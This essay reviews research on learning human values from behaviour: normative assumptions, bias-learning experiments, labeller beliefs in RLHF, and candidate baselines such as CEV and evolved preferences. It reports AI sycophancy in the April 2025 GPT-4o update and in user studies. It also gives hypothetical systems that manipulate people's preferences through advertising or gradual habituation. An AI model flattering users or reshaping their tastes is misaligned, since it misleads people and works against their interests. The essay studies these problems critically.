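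The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the brain does contain a tidy list of goals and a planning procedure, and the shortest program for someone's behaviour uses them. The sensible explanation would then be among the simplest, but so would its opposite and the degenerate explanations, so a learner that relied on simplicity could not choose between them. If the conjecture is true, the learner would do worse. Simplicity is usually turned into probability by halving an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit, so a sensible explanation that is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. No observation of the person's behaviour could correct this, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

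The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language that expressed the sensible explanation in a single symbol, but they would have to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list, are short. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations above, but probably not mixtures of them.

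A more promising idea is to look inside the person's head. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, given her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he probably will. The two goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If we could see that her brain was estimating probabilities from the cards and calling when she was likely to win, we would conclude that she wanted money. But her brain's signals are not labelled, so we would first have to work out which one represents "likely to win".

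### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and connect their result to Hume's point that an "ought" does not follow from an "is". A normative assumption is about which rewards are plausible or what counts as reasonable behaviour, so it can give us a reason to prefer one explanation over another that fits the data equally well.

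One possible assumption is that people are rational. This rules out explanations in which the woman does the worst thing available, but it fits perfectly with the degenerate explanation in which she wants to do everything she does. Assuming that people are *nearly* rational leaves room for mistakes, but the learner still needs a way to identify which choices are mistakes.

Stated regret is more informative. If the woman often says after lunch, "I knew I shouldn't have had that", her regret supports the temptation explanation. Regret about the decision is better evidence than disappointment with the outcome, since she might be disappointed only because the cake was stale. But she may say she regrets it only because her colleagues are on diets. Even sincere regret can come from a standard that the person would abandon on reflection, as it might for the young man whose family taught him to be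 ashamed of being gay. Engineers could train a system to detect unreliable statements, but they would need people to label the examples, and those people have their own biases.

Emotions can help to separate biases from values. Imagine three people who each pay too much for a bottle of wine. One has just seen a high random number, another has just been flattered by the seller, and a third has been given the same flattery while appearing on live television. Most people would say the random number caused a bias. They would probably think it reasonable to be generous in front of a large audience, and might be unsure about the private flattery. There is no logical difference between these cases, but we distinguish them because we think people care about how others treat them and what others think of them, and not about random numbers.

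Even a test for consistency needs assumptions of this kind. A man who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch is not inconsistent, because what he wants to eat depends on the time of day. Someone who keeps paying to swap A for B, B for C and C for A looks irrational, but she may be paying for the enjoyment of swapping.

The stories people tell about themselves are another source of normative assumptions. People tend to describe themselves as having a few deep concerns, and to dismiss small, isolated inclinations as quirks. Suppose a pilot flies faster whenever Wagner is playing. If he wants this, he should care about the playlist when he plans a flight. If he doesn't care about the playlist, and is surprised to hear about the pattern, the effect of the music is probably a quirk. But this test assumes that he knows what he wants better when planning than when flying.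 Stories can also be self-serving. A man who thinks of himself as generous may regard every refusal to give money as a lapse, and a learner that relied on his account would start giving his money away.

None of these assumptions is reliable by itself, but together they can settle some cases. The childless couple are content, do not regret their decision and describe it as part of the life they wanted. Someone who thinks the couple really value descendants above all must say that their contentment, lack of regret and account of themselves are also mistaken. That explanation fits everything the couple do, but it contradicts nearly every assumption people use to understand one another.

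Some researchers have suggested treating apparent biases as sensible uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory provide a model of human planning. They object that the approach would be extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

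A learner that is uncertain what counts as a mistake may have a reason to change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the product, infers that they like it. Suppose such a system assigns a 95% probability to the view that advertising does not alter what is good for a woman, and 5% to the view that whatever she craves afterwards is good for her. If it leaves her alone, it expects to achieve 10 units of value. If it makes her crave something cheap and plentiful, it achieves 100 units on the unlikely view and 9 on the likely one. The expected value of advertising is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55, so the system will run the advertisements.

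### Trying to learn the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could work out people's biases from data instead of having researchers specify them. They illustrate the risk of assuming the wrong bias with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that assumed she gave too much weight to short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

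The experiments used simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Others were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Two kinds gave too much weight to nearby rewards: one failed to foresee that it would give in to temptation, and the other took a long detour to avoid it. Each kind also had a noisy version, making 12 in total.

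A neural network played the part of the planner. In one method, the network learned how a simulated person planned from 7,000 grids whose rewards the researchers had revealed, and then used this to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another method had no access to any of the simulated people's rewards. It started with a network that imitated perfect planning, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the maximum reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the rewards it had inferred:

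| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from perfect planning, then adjust planner and rewards | 86.4% |
| Adjust planner and rewards with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the learner without a starting assumption correctly predicted 72.4% of their moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from perfect planning. But the better predictor learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, scoring 2.6% whichever kind of person it had observed. This suggests that its planner accounted for all the behaviour and the inferred rewards contained almost no information, much as in the degenerate explanation in which the woman wants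 nothing.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two methods that succeeded. A neural network only approximates planning, and an exact planner scored 98.1% with people who planned perfectly, compared with 86.9% for the method that learned from known rewards. They concluded that the loss from approximating planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Their detailed results are more mixed. Although the exact planner also did better with people who had a systematic bias but no noise, it scored only 8.7% with people who were noisy and unbiased, against 91.4% for the method that learned from known rewards.

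Better networks would reduce the error from approximation, but a learner would still need known rewards or a starting assumption about rationality. The methods also assume that a person plans the same way in every task, though people may be careful with money and impulsive about food.

### How wrong a theory of error can be

No model of human mistakes will ever be perfect, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

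An arbitrarily small error in a model of someone's behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. However, the proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observes, and real people are unlikely to differ from it in this way.

The encouraging result rules out such cases by assuming that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the reward, in a way that makes the best estimate stand out clearly. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never leads them to prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that there are simple exceptions. Where the assumption holds,

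average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from what the person really does, and c is larger when the best estimate stands out more clearly. Halving D halves the maximum error.

Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their play. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then gave the learner a series of models of the players, starting with near-perfect piloting and becoming more like the imitation. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as the model did, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the estimate.

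This helps anyone who already has a roughly correct theory of error, but it does not help anyone else find one. Hong and colleagues knew where the landing pad was, so they could tell that the players had crashed in the wrong place. In their theorem, D compares the person's behaviour with what the model predicts *given the true reward*, and they assume the data would identify this reward if the model were right.

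In the canteen example, if the temptation explanation is correct, a noisy-choice model that has the true reward but leaves out temptation predicts that the woman will take cake 35% of the time. She actually takes it 80% of the time, so D is large, at about 0.42. But the learner can calculate D only if it already has the true reward, in which salad is better by 0.61. If it instead chooses the reward that best fits her lunches, it gets a reward in which cake is better by 1.39. That reward predicts exactly how often she takes cake, so the learner can't detect the mistake.

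A known bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who could reach either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole on the way. A rational person would avoid the hole whichever reward she preferred, so her behaviour would not reveal her preference. An over-optimistic person would take the risk and head for the reward she preferred, so an observer who knew about her optimism could learn something about her preference.

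### What labellers believe about the AI

Many AI systems learn from people's comparisons as well as their actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare two examples of a system's behaviour and say which is better. Engineers then train the system to do more of what the labellers preferred. Here, the theory of error is an assumption about how labellers make these comparisons.

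*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a labeller's comparison of two behaviours may depend on how capable she thinks the system is. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road inland. A labeller who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road because it saves time. If the car is less reliable than she thinks, training it on her preference could send it over the edge. She is wrong about how well the car drives, though she has not misjudged the value of time or safety.

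Dandekar and colleagues first tested this in a simulation. A program had to cross a seven-by-seven grid to a goal worth 200 points while avoiding two cliff squares that cost 200, and every other step cost one point. With some fixed probability, it made a random move. Simulated labellers compared its routes while assuming a probability of random moves that might be wrong. After training on these comparisons, the program's average returns were:

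| Labellers' assumed rate of random moves | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the true rate was 10%, though, labellers who thought the program never made random moves did better than those who knew the truth. False beliefs tend to do damage, but larger errors don't always do more. When the true rate was 50%, for example, assuming 10% gave a lower return than assuming 0%.

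They then recruited 259 people online to see whether beliefs about a car affect real labellers. Some participants first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video. Each then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

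The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, which left 46 people in each. They analysed only the answers that participants said they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the car crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

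This is reasonable but not strong evidence that beliefs about a system can affect what labellers say they prefer. Dandekar and colleagues left nearly half of the participants and all the less confident answers out of their analysis. They also did not train a car on the participants' preferences, so the evidence that false beliefs make the trained system worse comes from the simulation and their mathematical argument.

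An engineer who ignored these beliefs could easily misread the results. Someone who had seen the crash and chose the slower car might seem to care more about safety than someone who had seen good driving, even if both cared equally and disagreed only about the car. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about a system's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour as training goes on. This should reduce mistakes from false beliefs. But if a labeller knew the fast car was just as safe and still preferred the slow one, the engineer would have to decide whether she was expressing a value or an irrational fear, and more facts about the car would not help.

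## Which human preferences could set the standard

To decide whether the labeller's preference for the slow car is a value or a fear, the engineer needs a baseline for judging behaviour correct or mistaken. The four main candidates are what people actually prefer, what they would prefer if they were better informed and more reflective, what natural selection shaped them to prefer, and standards that are not anyone's preferences. Each implies a different account of what counts as a mistake, and each needs a reason why a person, or a machine that serves her, should defer to it.

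### Actual preferences

The simplest baseline is what people want now. A mistake is then anything that fails to get someone what she wants. The woman in the childless couple makes a mistake when she forgets her pill, but not when she takes it. Her plans and what she says when asked also count toward what she wants, so this baseline doesn't assume that people want whatever they do.

The main argument for this baseline comes from autonomy:

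1. Adults are entitled to run their own lives as long as they don't wrong anyone else.
2. A machine that replaces what a woman wants with what she ought to want takes some of that control away from her.
3. So a machine that helps her should serve what she wants.

This doesn't assume people choose well. If a retired teacher spends his savings on publishing his bad novel, a machine that blocked the payment would be taking a decision that was his to make. People also tend to know their own lives better than outsiders do. Before 1973, the psychiatrists who treated contented gay men as ill were overriding preferences that the men themselves understood better.

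Premise 2 is incomplete, because a machine can also weaken someone's control over her life by giving her what she wants. This may happen when she wants agreement. AI researchers use the word *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of user discussions about ChatGPT, found people who welcomed its validation, including some who compared it to established psychotherapy techniques. About 9% of the discussions raised serious concerns, such as constant validation making people feel justified in cutting off friends. Respect for autonomy counts against stopping a lonely woman from getting a kind word she wants. The case is harder when someone likes the flattery but is worse off for it.

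### Whether people prefer flattery that harms them

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and three days later OpenAI began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of users who tried it beforehand liked it.

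OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

- honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w;
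- flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

Training favours honesty when w is below one third and flattery when it is above. A small change in w can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if nobody changes their opinion of either reply.

This episode is weaker evidence against actual preferences than it first appears. The users who disliked the update had preferences too, and OpenAI may have satisfied more people by withdrawing it. The mistake was to assume that approving of a reply shows what someone wants from an assistant. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

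*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled study in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. The researchers told one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the first version were about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. An expanded version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

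The result has two weaknesses as evidence that people prefer what serves them badly. First, the alternative was an AI instructed to find fault, so people may have preferred the flattering one only because they disliked being criticised. Second, the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. We can't say that flattery served them badly without knowing what they should have done, or what they would have wanted to do if they had heard the other side.

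Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoid the first problem by including a neutral AI. They had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

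In another of their studies, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of these AIs every other day for three weeks or used no AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, but this study avoids the second problem with the earlier one because participants rated their own social lives by their own standards.

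Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a result more favourable to AI. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to an AI or decided without one. The AI was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. But talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, and brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the effect on people's leanings, 82% expected the opposite.

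People don't always want more flattery. A third group talked to an AI instructed to be even more sycophantic. This reduced the benefit, and participants found the AI less useful and less enjoyable. There was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

These findings are compatible with those of Ibrahim and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount of flattery with a large amount, mostly in decisions about money, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality in conversations about personal problems. People may like some flattery more than none but dislike too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount users like best. That amount could still be more than is good for them in some conversations, even if the benefit of the information in an AI's advice usually outweighs the harm.

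Users are bad at noticing the effect. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as others described the critical one that way. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports an experiment in which novices solved problems with chatbots that varied in how sycophantic they were. One participant with a mistaken theory about the task rated the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable because it disagreed. When the more sycophantic one offered no alternative ideas, another participant blamed their own phrasing of the questions.

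A defender of actual preferences can therefore appeal to what people want for their lives as a whole instead of how they rate single replies. But the people in the three-week study could hardly have known that flattery was making their conversations with friends less satisfying. If the defender appeals to what they would have chosen had they known, the baseline is no longer their actual preferences.

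### Idealised preferences

When a woman with a severe peanut allergy reaches for a sauce without knowing that it contains peanuts, what she would want if she knew is a better guide than what she wants now. On *full-information theories*, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned clearly about them. A mistake is a choice that this better-informed version of her would advise against. This standard has some claim to authority over her because it uses her own concerns to correct her choices, just as a warning about the peanuts would, and she would be grateful for that warning once she learned about them.

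Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in 2004 and called it *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). An AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would do this for humanity as a whole, find the desires that converged, and use those as its goal. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* quotes this definition, but its author, Dearnaley, doubts that anyone without superhuman intelligence could tell whether the process converges, or whether it could produce more than one result. He adds that Yudkowsky reportedly considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

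A toy model shows why convergence is uncertain. Four people rate how strongly society should encourage people to have children, on a scale from 0 to 10. They start at 2, 4, 8 and 10. In each round of reflection, each person moves to the average of the views they take seriously, including their own. If they take seriously only views within 3 points of theirs, the first two move to 3, the other two move to 9, and all four stay there. If they take seriously views up to 4 points away, all four reach 6 after four rounds. Whether they agree therefore depends on how open-minded the designer makes them.

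Yudkowsky's proposal uses only the desires that converge, so an AI that followed it would not have to take sides where people remained divided. But something else would then determine the outcome. If society doesn't decide how much to spend on helping parents, for example, it will keep spending what it spends now.

The toy model also illustrates the second objection, that the conditions for idealising people already contain values. Even "knew more" requires someone to decide how the idealised person learns the facts. If the childless couple vividly imagined every way a sailor can drown, they might never sail again, but it would be odd to conclude that they had never really wanted to sail. Growing up together would probably reduce the differences between the Amish and their neighbours, which many Amish would regard as a loss.

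The condition about being the people we wish to be is the hardest to apply. A young gay man in 1960, ashamed because of what his family taught him, may wish he were attracted to women. If the AI first makes him more like the person he wishes to be, it removes his attraction to men. If it first gives him more knowledge and time to think, he may lose the shame and no longer wish to change. An advocate of CEV, like most people, would surely prefer the second order, but that is because we already think the shame is the mistake.

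An advocate of idealisation can reply that every baseline contains some values, and that leaving people misinformed is also a choice. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a completely neutral procedure, but an advocate who makes it gives up one attraction of idealisation, that designers would not have to decide what is worth wanting.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats informed preferences as a good standard when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people also change through drift or by adopting a new way of life, without becoming better informed. Suppose the woman in the couple takes up religion at forty and comes to want a large family. If she made no factual mistake before or after, full information would not show which of her two outlooks an AI should serve.

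Predicting what someone would want after years of reflection is also difficult in practice. Behaviour alone can't reveal what she wants now, so an AI would need even more assumptions to predict what she would want later, and she couldn't check the answer. The AI would also have to predict how she would respond to debunking arguments about the origins of her values. It is safer to give her the information that would change her mind than to act as though it already had. If she has heard it and still disagrees with the AI's prediction, the prediction may be wrong.

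### Evolved preferences

In December 2025 Dearnaley proposed replacing CEV with a definition of human values from evolutionary psychology. On his account, human values are the evolved adaptations that give people preferences about how things turn out. These preferences include liking flowers, seashores, temperatures of about 75°F, honesty, and freedom within limits. Some serve a person's own fitness, such as wanting all the money in the town's bank vaults, while others let people cooperate, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to someone else. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test. He wants the definition to give future AIs a clear research target, not a finished list of human values.

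He explains errors in human values by evolutionary mismatch. On his account, human values are adaptations to the lives of Stone Age hunter-gatherers in Africa, so they can be mistaken in an environment where they have become maladaptive. This is an advantage for value learning because the learner could use evidence about ancestral conditions as well as behaviour, which would give it some reason to expect that people who eat sweets want sweetness and not diabetes.

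The proposal leaves a great deal undecided because, according to Dearnaley, evolved moral intuitions give only a *partial ordering* of outcomes, meaning they rank some pairs of outcomes and not others. For example, they rank human extinction below both a society that prioritizes individual freedom and one that prioritizes group cohesion, but they may not rank one of those societies above the other. Dearnaley thinks this gives different societies room to suit their own circumstances.

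It is less clear why anyone should defer to this baseline. Dearnaley claims no moral authority for it, as in his earlier account of "ought". The engineer's "ought" gives a designer a reason to build what pleases users, but that reason applies whether or not their preferences evolved.

Sugar illustrates the difficulty. Dearnaley expects the AIs to ask whether they should respect people's maladaptive cravings and let them eat themselves to death, or serve the values people would have if they had evolved for their present environment. They might also look for a compromise, or develop a better version of Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite. He concedes that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer this question", because it makes its best predictions about populations in equilibrium, and people surrounded by cheap sugar are not.

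He notes that societies let people do as they like when little is at stake, but nag them and put warning labels on things when more is. Most people approve of this because they want to stay alive as well as eat sweets. He therefore returns to something like CEV. Where an adaptation is significantly maladaptive and has no easy fix, he wants the AIs to discuss with people what they would want under Yudkowsky's conditions and if they "also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

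This extra condition is a problem for the childless couple. If humans lived with reliable contraception for another hundred thousand years, people who wanted babies for their own sake would probably leave more descendants than those who mainly wanted sex, and the wish for babies would tend to grow stronger. An AI that consulted the "more evolved" couple might conclude that the present couple ought to want a child. Dearnaley's requirement that the AI discuss the matter with them would protect them, since they have already thought about it and are content. But then it is their reflection that protects them, and the evolutionary condition should give way to it.

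Limiting the condition to what is significantly maladaptive doesn't solve the problem. By the standard of fitness, a couple who have no children and help no relatives are behaving about as maladaptively as possible, while a craving for sugar that blinds a man at seventy hardly matters. If we want a theory of error to say that the man has a problem and the couple do not, fitness gives almost the opposite answer.

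A commenter describes the proposal as continuous with CEV, because the AI would still extrapolate human values after using evolutionary psychology to identify them. Dearnaley largely agrees. He replies that calling the proposal an alternative to CEV in his title was a simplification, but he still thinks evolutionary psychology gives researchers a firmer starting point.

Another commenter objects that deriving values from evolutionary psychology is likely to lead to tribalism, since humans evolved to favour their own group, and concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley answers that tribalism is now a mismatch. In a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, he thinks we should treat the whole species, together with our pets, as our tribe. The commenter points out that technologically advanced groups are destroying one another right now. Nuclear war would reduce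 nearly everyone's fitness, but a strong group that seized a weak neighbour's land with few losses might well increase its own. If mismatch were the only theory of error, that group's hostility would not be a mistake, so Dearnaley's answer works only when tribalism endangers the tribalists.

Dearnaley could rely instead on his restriction to values that the great majority of people share, but most people share some favouritism towards their own group. The restriction would also leave an AI without guidance on political values, which the commenter suggests divide people roughly in half.

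The proposal also conflicts with a value that some people hold very firmly. Dearnaley argues that moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, so extending it to an AI that people have built is a category error, like trying to drink from a mirage, even if the AI can really suffer. One commenter replies that any sentient being's suffering matters, "full stop", and that they would not want to lose this conviction even if evolution made it an error. Dearnaley warns that giving moral weight to a powerful, unaligned AI could lead to human extinction. The commenter answers that people can care about a being's suffering without taking that risk, since they could store such an AI, switched off, until they knew how to treat it safely and well. Dearnaley does not object to that plan.

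The disagreement about risk is therefore smaller than it looked, but the disagreement about values remains. The commenter may be wrong to think that suffering matters wherever it occurs, but showing this would require an argument about suffering. It is not enough to point out that sympathy evolved among evolved beings, just as the origin of parental love does not show that adoptive parents are mistaken to love their children.

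### Standards beyond preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption behind all three baselines, that an AI should match some set of preferences. They argue that preferences can't be the most basic standard because people have reasons for them. They propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role. The standard for a general assistant is the ideal of a good assistant, and a narrower system, such as a translation program, has narrower standards.

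They argue that current training methods already work this way. A labeller who compares two answers for OpenAI or Anthropic is usually judging which is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, not which she would like to receive. Her judgements are evidence about a standard her employer has specified, just as a figure-skating judge's scores are evidence about the skating rather than the judge's enjoyment. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports this description. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update was faulty by that standard even while the people testing it liked it.

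Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe some of what a good assistant does. It doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one situation carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which is best. When her immediate requests conflict with her values, it gives priority to her values, and it leaves her free to change them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them.

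On this view, the assistant's mistakes matter most. It can flatter a woman or take over her decisions, and we can often recognise these failures without a complete theory of what she values. A human assistant who cancelled his employer's contraceptive prescription because of a theory about evolution would be a bad assistant, even if he were right about evolution.

An assistant still needs a theory of error, however, because it has to tell someone's values apart from their requests before it can give the values priority. If the cola drinker asks for another case of cola, the assistant must judge whether the order expresses a settled choice or a lapse. Its role makes this easier by allowing it to ask him, and by limiting what it may do if it thinks he is making a mistake.

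Roles can also have bad standards. A psychiatrist in 1960 met the standards of his profession when he tried to cure a man of being gay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate and agree on its standards. That agreement gives the standards their authority. It is easier to reach than agreement about how to live, because an atheist and a nun could both want an assistant that doesn't lie to them. But people who depend on a system can lack the power to bargain over it, and children and animals can't bargain at all. Someone would have to represent them, and would need a view of what is good for them that doesn't come from the agreement.

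### When the AI changes what people want

An AI that learns preferences can also influence them. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people were more inclined to seek personal advice from friends and family than from an AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. Designers who judged the AI by how much people wanted it would count the slight increase in demand caused by flattery as an improvement.

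Suppose an entertainment assistant can leave a woman alone, in which case she goes sailing and values her weekend at 10. Or it can gradually get her used to watching videos. Her present self would value a weekend of videos at 4, but her later self would value it at 12. Which result is better depends on whose preferences count:

- If the present self's preferences decide, sailing wins by 10 to 4.
- If the assistant should satisfy whatever preferences she has at the time, videos win by 12 to 10.
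- If the later self gets weight w and the present self 1 − w, videos are worth 4 + 8w, so they win when w is above 0.75.

Under the third rule, if each self's weight depends on how long it lasts and she has forty years ahead of her, the later self will easily exceed 75%. An AI could then justify almost any lasting change in her tastes, as long as she ended up pleased.

Always using the present self's preferences would prevent this, but it would also protect preferences that people are better off losing. It would help the young man in 1960 stay ashamed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that people's preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, so even a preference that no AI has influenced may not deserve protection.

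We need a way to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2024), who find no obvious way to draw the line. Requiring consent in advance could rule out legitimate influence, since the young man might have refused to meet the people who later freed him from his shame. Approval afterwards is no better as a test, because successful manipulation usually produces it. It seems more promising to look at how the change happened. The young man heard arguments, met people and could have walked away, whereas the woman's assistant changed her taste by repetition and never told her what it was doing. This comparison relies on a standard for how people should influence one another, and that standard is not simply either person's preference.

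### Contraception and sugar under each baseline

The four baselines give different results for the childless couple and the man who drinks two litres of cola a day. This again assumes that the man wants to keep his sight more than he wants the cola.

| Baseline | What counts as a mistake | The couple's contraception | The man's cola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Failing to get what one now wants | No mistake | A mistake, judged by what he wants most; no mistake, judged by his purchases alone |
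| Idealised preferences | Choosing what one would reject if informed and reflective | No mistake, unless reflection would change their minds | Almost certainly a mistake |
| Evolved preferences | Acting on a value that has become maladaptive | A mistake if fitness decides; probably not if their own reflection does | A mismatch, but Dearnaley's theory leaves open whether to respect the craving |
| Standards of a role | The assistant's failure to help as it should | The assistant should reorder the pills | The assistant should tell him about the risk, offer help and leave the decision to him |

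Only the evolved baseline gives the assistant a reason to treat the couple's ordinary, settled choice as an error, and that reason lasts only until the assistant considers the couple's own reflection. The couple could still be wrong under the idealised baseline. If they are avoiding parenthood only because they falsely believe that any child of theirs would inherit a fatal disease, they would want to know that the belief is false. A good assistant would tell them about the genetic test and still send the reminder about the pill.

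The baselines differ more on what the man's mistake is than on what would help him. A drug that safely reduced his craving would let him keep his sight, which he wants now and would still want on reflection. It would also bring his appetite closer to what suits his environment. A good assistant could suggest the drug and let him decide.

Suppose instead that he understands the risk completely and, after long thought, would rather have twenty years with cola than forty without it. Then neither his actual nor his idealised preferences give the assistant a reason to stop buying it. If the assistant serves only his preferences, his children count only as far as he cares about them. A good assistant respects other people too, so it could ask whether he has talked to his children about his decision, and then place the order.
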